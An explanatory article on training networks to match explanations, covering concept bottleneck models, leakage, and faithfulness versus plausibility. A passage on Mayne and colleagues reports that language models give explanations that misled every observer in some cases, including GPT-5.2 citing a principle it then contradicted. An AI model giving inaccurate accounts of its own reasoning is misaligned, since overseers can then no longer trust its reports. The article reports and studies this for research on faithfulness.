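# Training neural networks to match their natural-language explanations

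## What does it mean to train a network to match an explanation?

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. People usually ask for an explanation of what it has learned only after training. In a smaller line of research, researchers specify the explanation first, as a list of named properties, a set of marked pixels or words, or a sentence, and then train the network to match it. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) cites programs from 2009 that recognised faces and animals by first predicting named attributes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs.

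### Networks, losses and training

A network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a *weight* (the strength of that connection), adds up the results, and passes on a single number computed from the total. This number is the neuron's *activation* for a given input, and the list of numbers that a whole layer produces is also called an activation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in a network for photographs, the first layers may respond to edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The layers take on these roles as training adjusts the weights, without anyone assigning them by hand.

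Training needs a *loss*, a formula that turns the network's mistakes into one number. Suppose a radiologist grades the severity of arthritis in a knee x-ray as 3 and the network outputs 2.4. A common loss squares the gap, which gives 0.36; an output of 3 would give 0. An algorithm then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over many examples. Training doesn't directly push the network towards anything the loss leaves out.

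An ordinary loss measures only a network's answers, so a low loss doesn't show how the network computes them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two networks can give identical answers through radically different computations, one using features that still work in new conditions and the other using a shortcut that doesn't.

### Explaining afterwards, and explaining in advance

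A *post hoc* explanation describes a finished network that wasn't trained to match it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose activation is large whenever the word "blue" appears and close to zero otherwise. If raising the activation also moves the output towards blue-related things, and lowering it moves the output away from them, we can reasonably label the neuron "blue". But the label is a hypothesis, and such labels often fail because many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things.

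A common post hoc tool is the *probe*, a small, separately trained model that predicts a property from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Madsen and colleagues trace this and several other weaknesses of post hoc methods to ordinary training, which does not require internal variables that match human words, so a method that searches for them afterwards is not guaranteed to find any.

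Koh and colleagues trained standard networks to grade knee x-rays and to identify birds, then fitted simple probes to predict properties that people have names for, such as bone spurs and wing colour. The standard networks did their tasks well enough, but the probes predicted the properties much less accurately than networks trained on those properties did. On the x-rays, the probes had an average error (root mean square) of 0.68, compared with 0.53 to 0.54 for the networks trained on them. On the birds, the probes were wrong 9.3% of the time, compared with 3.1 to 3.4%.

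Training on an explanation adds a second term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{explanation}}$$

The new loss term measures how badly the network fits the explanation, and λ sets how much weight that misfit gets relative to wrong answers. When λ is zero, the loss is the ordinary one. *Conformity* is the degree to which the trained network satisfies the explanation. Some methods also change the network's architecture, so that part of the fit comes from the architecture itself.

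A post hoc label that fits a network is a discovery, since it could have failed to fit, whereas a trained-in label fits at least partly because the loss rewarded the fit. Madsen and colleagues see an advantage in training the labels in. They note that equally accurate networks can yield contradictory post hoc explanations of the same input, while a list of concepts chosen beforehand gives every training run the same interface. This makes the runs easier to compare, although different weights can still compute the same named concepts in different ways.

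### What the explanation can constrain

The most direct method is to make the network compute its prediction from *concepts*. A concept here is a property that a person can name, paired with the network variable that is supposed to represent it. Koh and colleagues used knee x-rays with *concept annotations*, which are labels for properties such as how narrow the joint space is and whether there are bone spurs. Their network first computes values for ten such properties, then computes the arthritis grade from those values alone. The layer that holds them is called a *concept bottleneck*. If a radiologist notices that a supposed bone spur is only an image artefact, they can overwrite its value and see what grade the network then gives. Changing an internal variable or an input in this way is called an *intervention*.

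Another family of methods keeps the network's architecture unchanged and penalises the network for relying on the wrong features. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) added a small grey patch to one corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. Ross and colleagues then marked the patches as irrelevant and added a "right reasons" term to the usual "right answers" term in the loss. The new term measures how sensitive the network's output is to a tiny change in each marked pixel, and penalises the square of that sensitivity. This raised test accuracy to about 96%, which is what the same network achieves on digits without patches.

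The explanation in that experiment only prohibits the answer from depending on the patch. The network can use the other pixels in any way. The method also assumes, as Ross and colleagues state explicitly, that constraining an explanation changes the network's behaviour if the explanation describes that behaviour faithfully. This is a modest assumption for sensitivities, because they come directly from the network's own computations.

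Training can also make internal variables match given labels without forcing the prediction through them. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) treats a layer's activations as a point in a space with many axes. Its module first rescales the activations and removes the correlations between axes. It then rotates the space so that pictures from a labelled set of airplanes score as high as possible on one axis, pictures of beds on another, and so on for each chosen concept. The labelled pictures can come from a separate collection, and any leftover axes have no name. Chen and colleagues say that the method "only enlightens what the network is doing" and does not provide a full understanding of its computations.

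Finally, the explanation can be a free-form sentence. A language model might answer that a patient probably has heart disease and add that the patient's age was the deciding factor. Developers can train a model to write such sentences on explanations that people wrote. But the explanation is a separate output from the diagnosis, and the loss only measures how closely the explanation resembles human writing, not whether it describes the computation that produced the diagnosis.

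### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. They credit the terms to work from 2017 and 2019, but their paper has become a standard statement of the difference. Their example is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations, whose output will tend to be plausible but comes with no assurance of faithfulness. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on a persuasive but false account of why a program expects a defendant to reoffend.

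An explanation can also be useful without describing how a system works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People using it would make better decisions because the sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though none of the highlights would reflect how the system works. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats utility as a third property, separate from the other two.

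Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, and that a network advertised as "inherently interpretable" must pass the same tests as any post hoc method. This warning is quite relevant to explanations used as training targets, because people wrote them and they were therefore plausible before training began.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. If a model changes its diagnosis when only the patient's age changes, a faithful explanation should have mentioned age. They tested 18 language models, using other language models as observers, and found that explanations produced 11 to 37% of the possible improvement over predictions made without them. Between 5 and 15% of explanations misled every observer. In one case,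 GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, had to choose between driving straight into four men and swerving into four women. It drove straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were exchanged, it swerved, contrary to that principle.

### Five conditions for a trained-in explanation

Madsen and colleagues break the requirement down further for explanations in terms of internal variables. They define a concept as a variable that takes part in the computation, paired with a written card that has a short label, a one-sentence description and some characteristic words. An explanation built from these concepts can be wrong about what a variable does, or a card can be wrong about what its variable contains.

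Their starting point is a sum. A language model gives every possible next word *y* a score, and the explanation splits that score into parts:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept *c*, and $\rho(y)$ is the part that belongs to no concept. Suppose the word "goal" has a score of 5, of which the concept "sports" contributes 3, "football" contributes 1, and the remaining 1 belongs to no concept.

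*Nativeness* requires that the variables be part of the computation that produces the output. A network that grades arthritis directly from an image and predicts bone spurs on a side branch does not meet this requirement. Koh and colleagues observe that in such designs, changing the side prediction does not change the final answer.

*Agreement* requires that the explanation predict the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out. The predicted and the observed change in the score may differ by no more than a set tolerance ξ:

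$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi$$

In the example, setting the contribution of "sports" to zero should lower the score from 5 to 2. This holds exactly (ξ = 0) when the score is the sum of the contributions.

*Validity* requires that training has prepared the network for the intervention. If the training text contained no blanks, the change in score after blanking out a word reflects the network's response to an unfamiliar input more than the word's importance. Madsen and colleagues avoid this problem by training on text with masked words, and they count an edit to a concept variable as valid only if it stays within the range of values seen in practice.

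Nativeness, agreement and validity together make up *causal faithfulness*, which means that the explanation correctly predicts what happens to the output when the named variable changes. None of the three depends on the wording of the card, so relabeling "sports" as "weather" would not change the arithmetic.

The *interpretation* condition requires the wording on each card to accurately describe what its variable encodes. An explanation has *semantic faithfulness* when the words attached to a variable describe its contents correctly and completely. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The explanation still correctly predicts what happens when someone turns the variable down. But a person who turns it down to reduce talk of sports also changes how the network handles gender, and an auditor looking for the influence of gender would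 find only the word "sports".

Such surplus information is called *leakage*. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports that, with enough leakage, a network's trained concept values can predict the right answer better than the true concepts do. A label can also overstate what the network has learned. When Chen and colleagues trained an "airplane" axis in an early layer, the axis represented white or grey objects on a blue background. Airplanes scored high on it, as the training required, but the network had no concept of an airplane at that depth.

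The last condition is *coverage*, which requires the named variables to account for at least a stated share of the prediction and the explanation to report the rest openly. In the "goal" example the share is four fifths. Madsen and colleagues treat coverage as part of semantic faithfulness, but an explanation can have one without the other, and the two are easier to follow separately. If the unlabelled part were 4.5 out of 5, the sum would still be exact and every card could still be correct, but the explanation would describe only a tenth of the score. Madsen and colleagues address this danger with loss terms that penalise a large unlabelled part.

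A network could meet all five conditions and remain mostly undescribed. In Steerling-8B, the conditions apply to the concept variables, which sit just before the output, and not to the many layers that compute them. Madsen and colleagues say that their definition does not promise "total mechanistic transparency". The *unexplained remainder* therefore includes both the unlabelled part of the score and any computation in the network that has no human-readable label.

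When training makes an explanation true, one view is that we have learned something real about the network, because its output now depends on variables whose meaning and effect a person can state, test and use. Another view is that we have learned mainly that the training worked, because computation that nobody has described still determines what those variables contain and may also produce much of the rest of the network's behavior. A low explanation loss is compatible with both views, since it measures only how well the network matches the explanation, not what else the network does to achieve that match.

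## How does a concept bottleneck force a prediction through named concepts?

A network with a concept bottleneck first predicts named concepts from its input, then predicts its answer from those concepts alone. Koh and colleagues gave the design its present name and form in 2020, long after ordinary networks had overtaken earlier versions in accuracy. More than a hundred papers have followed.

### An encoder and a head

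The network has two parts in sequence. The *encoder*, *g*, converts an input *x*, such as a photograph, into one number per concept. The *head*, *f*, converts those numbers into the answer. If ĉ stands for the concept values that the encoder computes and ŷ for the answer, then

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) = f(g(x))$$

The encoder is usually a large image network, while the head may be just a weighted sum. Koh and colleagues build a bottleneck by resizing one layer of an ordinary network so that it has one neuron per concept. They then add a loss term that penalises the difference between each neuron's output and its concept's label. People need to label concepts only in the training data, because the trained network computes the concept values for new images.

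Here is a small example with invented numbers. A network has to tell a Savannah sparrow from a Le Conte's sparrow, two similar North American birds, using three concepts: a striped chest, a white throat and a warm-coloured eyebrow. Its head computes a score:

$$s = 3\,\hat{c}_{\text{stripes}} + 1\,\hat{c}_{\text{throat}} - 2\,\hat{c}_{\text{eyebrow}} - 1$$

A positive score means Savannah sparrow and a negative one means Le Conte's. The photograph shows a Savannah sparrow with a striped chest, a white throat and no warm colour above the eye, so the true concept values are 1, 1 and 0. But a shadow falls across the chest, and the encoder outputs 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3. The score is 0.3 + 0.8 − 0.6 − 1 = −0.5, so the model wrongly predicts Le Conte's. The usual formula for converting a score to a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), gives the Savannah sparrow 38%.

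A person who sees the stripes in the photograph can change the first value from 0.1 to 1. The other two values stay the same, and only the head runs again. The score becomes 3 + 0.8 − 0.6 − 1 = 2.2, and the probability of a Savannah sparrow rises to 90%. Because the head is linear, the person could have calculated the effect beforehand. The value rises by 0.9 and its weight is 3, so the score rises by 2.7.

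Such a correction changes only the network's record of the bird. Koh and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which swelling accompanies severe arthritis but doesn't cause it. Correcting the network's value for swelling could still improve its grade of the arthritis, even though reducing the patient's swelling would not change the arthritis.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes, which differ mainly in what the head receives as input while it learns. In the formulas, $L_Y$ is the loss for a wrong answer and $L_{C_j}$ is the loss for a wrong value of concept *j*. Training example *i* consists of an input, its true concept labels and the right answer. The notation "arg min" means the version of *f* or *g* with the smallest total loss.

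*Independent* training fits the two parts separately:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}),\, y^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big)$$

The head trains only on true labels, which for the sparrow are 1, 1 and 0. But once the network is in use, the head receives the encoder's imperfect estimates, such as 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, which it was not trained to handle.

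*Sequential* training fits the encoder in the same way, then holds it fixed and trains the head on its outputs:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big)$$

The head can now adapt to the encoder's frequent errors. If the encoder often misses stripes on the chest, training can shift the head's weight from the chest concept to the throat concept. The species labels still don't affect the encoder.

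*Joint* training fits both parts at once:

$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

This is the loss from the previous section, with a task term and an explanation term. Errors in the predicted species now change the encoder too, so training can adjust the concept values to make the species prediction more accurate. The size of this effect depends on λ. If we use squared errors for the sparrow, the task term is about 0.39 and the concept term is 0.81 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.94. With λ = 1, the concept term makes up most of the loss. With λ = 0.01, it contributes less than 0.01 of a total of about 0.40, so training can reduce the loss much more by correcting the species than by correcting the concepts. As λ grows large, the result approaches sequential training.

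### The x-ray and bird experiments of 2020

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two collections of images. One, from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), contains 36,369 observations of knees from 4,172 patients. Each observation has a severity grade, which Koh and colleagues reduced to four levels, from 0 to 3. Radiologists had also assessed 18 other signs, and Koh and colleagues kept the ten that were present in more than 5% of the training images. Radiologists use these signs to assign the grade, which makes the task unusually well suited to a bottleneck.

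The second collection, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers, not bird experts, had labeled the photographs for 312 attributes, and they often disagreed, for instance on whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues resolved these disagreements by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were marked as having black wings, every crow was given that label. All training photographs of a species therefore carry identical concept labels, which describe the species more than the individual photograph. Koh and colleagues kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species shared.

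The x-ray head was a small three-layer network, and the bird head was a weighted sum. For joint training, Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high. This λ was 1 for x-rays and 0.01 for birds. The x-ray figures below are root mean square errors, and lower is better for all the figures. The standard network was trained without concept labels, so its concept errors come from probes.

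| Network | X-rays: error in grade | X-rays: concept error | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

Koh and colleagues described the bottleneck networks as comparable to standard networks in task accuracy. They were slightly better on x-rays, but the description is generous for birds. There, the independent and sequential networks made over a third more mistakes than the standard one, and joint training closed only part of the gap. Another network predicted the bird concepts on a side branch, so its answer didn't have to depend on them, and it got only 16.2% of species wrong. This suggests that the concept labels themselves were useful, and that accuracy on birds fell because the bottleneck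 networks had to predict species from the concepts alone.

The sequential bottleneck network also did as well with about a quarter of the x-rays as the standard network did with all of them. There was no comparable saving on birds. The x-ray network used fewer images but more labels, since a quarter of the x-rays with eleven labels each needs nearly three times as many labels as the full set with one each. Koh and colleagues argue that this can be a good trade in medicine, where a new image may require an invasive procedure but a doctor already looking at one can add labels cheaply.

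They also worked out a simplified case that shows where the saving might come from. Each of *k* concepts is a noisy weighted sum of *d* input numbers, and the answer is a noisy weighted sum of the concepts. A model's excess error is the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. Let *q* be the answers' share of the total noise (measured as variance), with the concepts contributing the rest. As the number of training examples grows, the excess errors of an independent bottleneck and a standard model satisfy

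$$\frac{\text{excess error with bottleneck}}{\text{excess error without}} \le 1 - q\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)$$

With ten concepts, 1,000 input numbers and answers ten times as noisy as the concepts, the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the excess error of a model that predicts the answer directly from the input, because only ten weights have to be learned from the noisy answers instead of 1,000. If the concepts are as noisy as the answers, the bound rises to about a half. The calculation assumes that the concepts contain all the information the input has about the answer, which may not be true of real lists of concepts.

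In a final experiment, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path. They then shuffled the pairings in the test images. The standard network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, compared with 48.2 to 49.6% for the bottleneck models. Several species share each concept, so a concept such as black wings appears against many backgrounds during training. The background therefore predicts a concept less reliably than it predicts a species. Koh and colleagues caution that an arbitrary set of concepts might not give the same protection.

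### Correcting concepts after training

The most novel part of the 2020 work was correcting concepts at test time, on new images after training. Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's corrections by replacing the network's concept values with the dataset's labels. On x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

How much corrections helped depended on the training scheme. When the simulated expert replaced all ten values, the independent network did best because its head had been trained on true concept values, although it did slightly worse than the others without corrections. Koh and colleagues also trained a joint x-ray network with λ = 0.01, and giving it the true values slightly increased its error. Its encoder's values had drifted too far from the concepts for the head to use the true values properly. Corrections also helped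 a linear head less than the three-layer head, even though the two were about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference.

In the sequential and joint networks for birds, the head received raw concept scores, which can be any number, so a label of "present" did not determine which score to enter. Koh and colleagues used a very high score from the training data (the 95th percentile) for "present" and a very low one (the 5th) for "absent". These corrections did not improve the joint network, which was the most accurate of the three without corrections. Corrections did help after they rebuilt it so that the head received probabilities between 0 and 1, but its error without corrections then rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

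Koh and colleagues corrected the birds' concepts in random order, which wastes effort on concepts that were already right. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found that halving the error on birds took 43 corrections in random order but only 12 when they started with the concepts the model was least certain about. Correcting every concept brought the error to 0%, but the labels are the same for every bird of a species, so a full set practically identifies the species. On SkinCon, a collection of skin-disease images, the model still got about 29% of the answers wrong after they had corrected every concept.

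Shin and colleagues also found that corrections can make predictions worse. A common practice, which Koh and colleagues had followed, is to enter 0 for any concept that the photograph doesn't show, even though a hidden wing may still be black. When Shin and colleagues applied this practice to birds whose concepts the network had already predicted perfectly, the error rose to more than seven times its starting level. Majority voting causes a different problem. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but a few have white ones. For those few, the network tends to predict the right species only if it wrongly predicts black underparts, so correcting the concept to "white" can make it misidentify a bird it had classified correctly.

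Real experts also make mistakes. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) created pictures of fictional robots whose type depends on seven body parts, according to a rule they set. A standard network classified 88% of the robots correctly. Checking every uncertain concept independently, with perfect answers, raised a bottleneck's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. With a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time, correcting at most one concept per robot gave 88.6%, but correcting all the uncertain ones gave 86.0%. In another version, the list of concepts lacked some foot shapes that appeared only in the test images. Even with perfect corrections, the bottleneck then reached only 85.7%, below the standard network, because nobody can correct a concept that isn't on the list.

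In the largest test with people, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two studies with 705 participants in total. In one, 342 people sorted photographs of the two sparrow species from the example above, some with help from a six-concept bottleneck that was right on 80% of the photographs. People working alone were right 73% of the time. Those who saw only the network's answer reached 79%, those who also saw its concepts 82%, and those who could change the concepts 83%. Both groups with concepts did reliably better than people working alone, but not reliably better than the group that saw only the answer.

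About a third of the people who could change concepts never did so. The others reached 86%, which did beat the answer-only group. They may have been more diligent, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because leaving out inactive participants made no such difference in their other study. In that study, people tried to spot fraudulent emails using vaguer concepts such as "time pressure", and those who could change the concepts did no better than those who saw only the answer. In the sparrow study, participants changed a wrong concept value only 33% of the time. The 2020 results are better read as an upper limit on what correction can achieve, because the simulated experts fixed every error they were shown.

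### How the design has spread and changed

In their survey *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found two concept bottleneck papers from 2020, two from 2021, six from 2022, 11 from 2023, 33 from 2024 and 50 from 2025. More than 80% deal only with images, but researchers have also built bottlenecks for text, video, time series and protein design.

The biggest change is in where the concepts come from. Annotation is expensive, since a task with ten concepts needs ten extra labels for each example. Many recent systems therefore ask a language model to propose the concepts and use a model trained on images and text to detect them, though what that model detects may not match the concept's name. Other systems first look for recurring patterns in the data, which a person or a language model then names.

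Most systems represent concept values as continuous numbers, as Koh and colleagues did. Some allow only fixed categories such as yes and no, partly to limit leakage. Others compute a range of likely values so that a person can see where the network is unsure. Knab and colleagues point out that a value of zero is ambiguous in most designs. For example, a zero for "outdoors" could mean that the scene is indoors or that the picture doesn't show enough to tell.

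Linear heads remain by far the most common, but researchers have also tried logical rules, small neural networks and language models. All three training schemes are still in use. Joint training lets the parts adapt to each other but encourages leakage. Sequential training reduces leakage, but users may not know what values the head was trained on. Independent training suits corrections best and requires concept labels for both parts. Newer systems try to extend the effect of each correction, for example by adjusting related concepts automatically or reapplying a past correction to similar images.

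Some designs add a bypass, a second path that carries information from the input to the head without passing through the concepts. This recovers accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. Koh and colleagues had already noted that the bypass may carry information about the concept a person is trying to correct. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accuracy gap that motivates such additions persists.

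There are many concept bottleneck designs, but Knab and colleagues found no standard protocol for evaluating them. Most papers report task accuracy, concept accuracy or the effect of corrections, but rarely examine how these interact, and studies with real users are scarce. Skirzyński and colleagues found that 72 of 123 papers since 2020 used CUB, while only six used the knee x-rays. They object that CUB has noisy and missing labels, and that correcting a bird's wing colour serves no clear practical purpose.

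Skirzyński and colleagues propose measuring how much human work a bottleneck saves. In their test, networks checked completed Sudoku boards and passed any uncertain board to a person. The networks had to be 99% accurate on the boards they decided themselves. The 27 concepts were whether each row, column and block was valid. When the boards were clearly legible, a standard network could decide only 2.6% of them by itself, while a basic bottleneck decided about 80%. This task strongly favours bottlenecks, because the concepts are complete and a fixed rule turns them into the answer. The researchers expect similar benefits in checking documents, where a valid form must also meet many separate conditions.

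### What the design promises

In a bottleneck without a bypass, one property follows directly from the formula *f*(*g*(*x*)). If two inputs *x* and *x′* produce the same concept values, they must receive the same answer:

$$g(x) = g(x') \;\Rightarrow\; f(g(x)) = f(g(x'))$$

Two x-rays from different hospitals and machines will get the same grade if all ten of their concept values agree, regardless of the training scheme or how well the training went. This means the head computes the grade entirely from the concept values, so anyone can find the effect of a correction by running the head again.

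According to Knab and colleagues, the design also assumes that once the concepts are known, the input contains no more information about the *right* answer (*y* ⊥ *x* | *c*). This assumption is about the task, and it is false if the list of concepts is incomplete. The property above still holds with an incomplete list because it concerns only the network, though the network may then be less accurate. For a radiologist, the promise is that the ten values on the screen include everything about the x-ray that can affect the network's grade.

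## Do the trained concepts carry more information than their names say?

Trained concepts usually carry more information than their names describe, because a concept's value is a number that can vary without changing how a person reads it. A radiologist would read both 0.91 and 0.97 as "bone spurs present", but the head receives the exact numbers, and training can tie the difference between them to something unrelated to bone spurs. The grade still depends only on the ten values, though these can contain extra information, called leakage, that the ten names don't describe.

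### One bit inside a "yes"

Suppose a network has to tell apart two equally common bird species that both have wing bars, and its only concept is "has wing bars". The encoder outputs 0.91 for every bird of species A and 0.97 for every bird of species B. Both values round to "yes", so the concept prediction is always correct. But a head that predicts species B whenever the value exceeds 0.94 also classifies every bird correctly.

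We can measure the surplus in bits. The *entropy* H(Y) is the uncertainty about the species Y, which is 1 bit for two equally common species. *Mutual information* is the amount by which learning something else reduces that uncertainty. For the true concept C and the trained value Ĉ,

$$I(Y;C) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

$$I(Y;\hat{C}) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid \hat{C}) = 1 - 0 = 1$$

The true concept therefore carries no information about the species, while the trained value carries all of it. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the trained values add for someone who already knows the true concepts:

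$$I(Y;\hat{C} \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid \hat{C}, C)$$

This is also 1 bit in the example. For real networks, they estimate it by training one classifier on the true concept values and another on both the true and trained values, then comparing how well the two predict the answer. On artificial data, the estimate fell as they reduced the leak, but it was sometimes negative on small datasets, which is impossible for a true amount of information.

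The ordinary concept loss does little to prevent this. A common loss for yes-or-no labels is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label, which is 0.09 for species A and 0.03 for species B. Raising A's value to 0.97 would reduce the average concept loss by only 0.03. But the head could then do no better than give each species a probability of one half, which has a loss of 0.69. With joint training and λ = 1, the total loss is therefore much lower if the two values stay different.

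### The first demonstrations

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, reduced the bottleneck for knee x-rays to a single concept, testing each of the ten concepts in turn. When the head received the concept's true value, the error in the grade ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. Independently trained networks did about as well, with errors of 0.58 to 0.79. Jointly trained networks had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts, so a number labelled as one sign of arthritis carried most of their information about the grade.

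Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which pixels influenced each concept in the bird networks. The value for wing pattern responded to the whole bird, and the value for leg colour did not respond to the legs. This evidence is weaker because, as they acknowledge, the mapping methods may be unsuited to the task.

In joint training, errors in the answer change the encoder, so some leakage is unsurprising. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues ruled out that explanation by training sequentially. The task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. The only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the images. The true concepts were therefore always "no", so a head that used them could only guess, with 50% accuracy, while a head that used the trained values reached 69%.

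They argue that a concept probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so it also reflects the digit's general shape. The "is a 4" value closely tracked the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone was enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy. This extra information can therefore arise even if the answers never influence the encoder.

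In a second experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used three independent concepts, and the right answer was "yes" when at least two were present. They left the third concept out of the bottleneck and measured the chance that a network scores a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, counting ties as half. If a network uses only the true values of the other two concepts, its best possible result is 1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875, because a quarter of the pairs are ties in which both examples have exactly one of those two concepts. The jointly trained network reached 0.999, so its two concept values must have carried information about the third.

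Giving the network an extra, unlabelled variable did not solve the problem. The variable did not reliably represent the missing concept, and it sometimes held information about the labelled concepts. Concept whitening failed too, because variables can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

### Rounding the values

A simple remedy is to round each value to 0 or 1 before passing it to the head. Havasi and colleagues proposed these *hard* bottlenecks in 2022; *soft* bottlenecks pass on probabilities or raw scores. In the wing-bar example, both values become 1, so the head can again only guess.

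The resulting loss of accuracy depends on how much the network relied on the surplus. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) tested an *autoregressive* version of the hard design, which predicts the concepts one after another, taking earlier ones into account. They deliberately left some useful properties off each concept list. On birds, accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 77.6% for an ordinary soft bottleneck. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, it was 68.9% compared with 73.8%. On two artificial datasets whose listed concepts contained little information about the answer, accuracy fell from about 100% to 24% and 30%.

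Havasi and colleagues also added a bypass to recover accuracy, but *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) observes that this makes the network harder to interpret and correct.

Researchers disagree about whether rounding removes leakage completely, partly because they define leakage differently. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as information that is in the soft values but not the hard ones, so a hard bottleneck cannot leak by definition. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about simple images. Errors can also carry information. If the encoder wrongly output "no wing bars" for every bird of species A, the rounded value would separate the species perfectly. This leak would be easy to notice because the concept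 would be wrong for half the birds, whereas soft values of 0.91 and 0.97 both count as correct.

### Penalising the surplus during training

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the usual training objective never creates a bottleneck in the information-theoretic sense. It rewards each variable for containing its concept but doesn't penalise the variable for containing anything else. In the worst case, a variable could encode the whole image and still satisfy the concept loss.

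Their remedy, the *minimal* concept bottleneck, adds a term that penalises whatever the concept label cannot predict about the variable. For yes-or-no concepts this amounts to a squared distance from a fixed target:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{concept}} + \gamma \sum_j \big(z_j - t(c_j)\big)^2$$

Here $z_j$ is the raw score for concept *j*, before it is converted to a probability. The target *t* is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. In the wing-bar example, probabilities of 0.91 and 0.97 correspond to raw scores of 2.31 and 3.48, with penalties of 0.47 and 0.23. The penalty is zero only when both scores equal 3, and then no threshold can separate the species. To correct a concept, a person replaces its score with the target. Koh and colleagues used a percentile of the training scores instead.

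To measure the extra information, Almudévar and colleagues chose properties that help with the task but were not on the concept list, such as the floor colour in pictures of simple shapes. They estimated the share of uncertainty about these properties that the concept variables removed beyond what the true concepts removed. The table shows this share and the task accuracy, both in per cent.

| Network | Shapes: surplus | Shapes: accuracy | CIFAR-10: surplus | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Birds: surplus | Birds: accuracy |
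|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary soft bottleneck | 18.1 | 100.0 | 18.5 | 73.8 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Minimal, low γ | 2.5 | 100.0 | 18.0 | 72.4 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
| Minimal, medium γ | 0.2 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 70.8 | 2.8 | 77.4 |
| Minimal, high γ | 0.0 | 30.1 | 17.6 | 70.5 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

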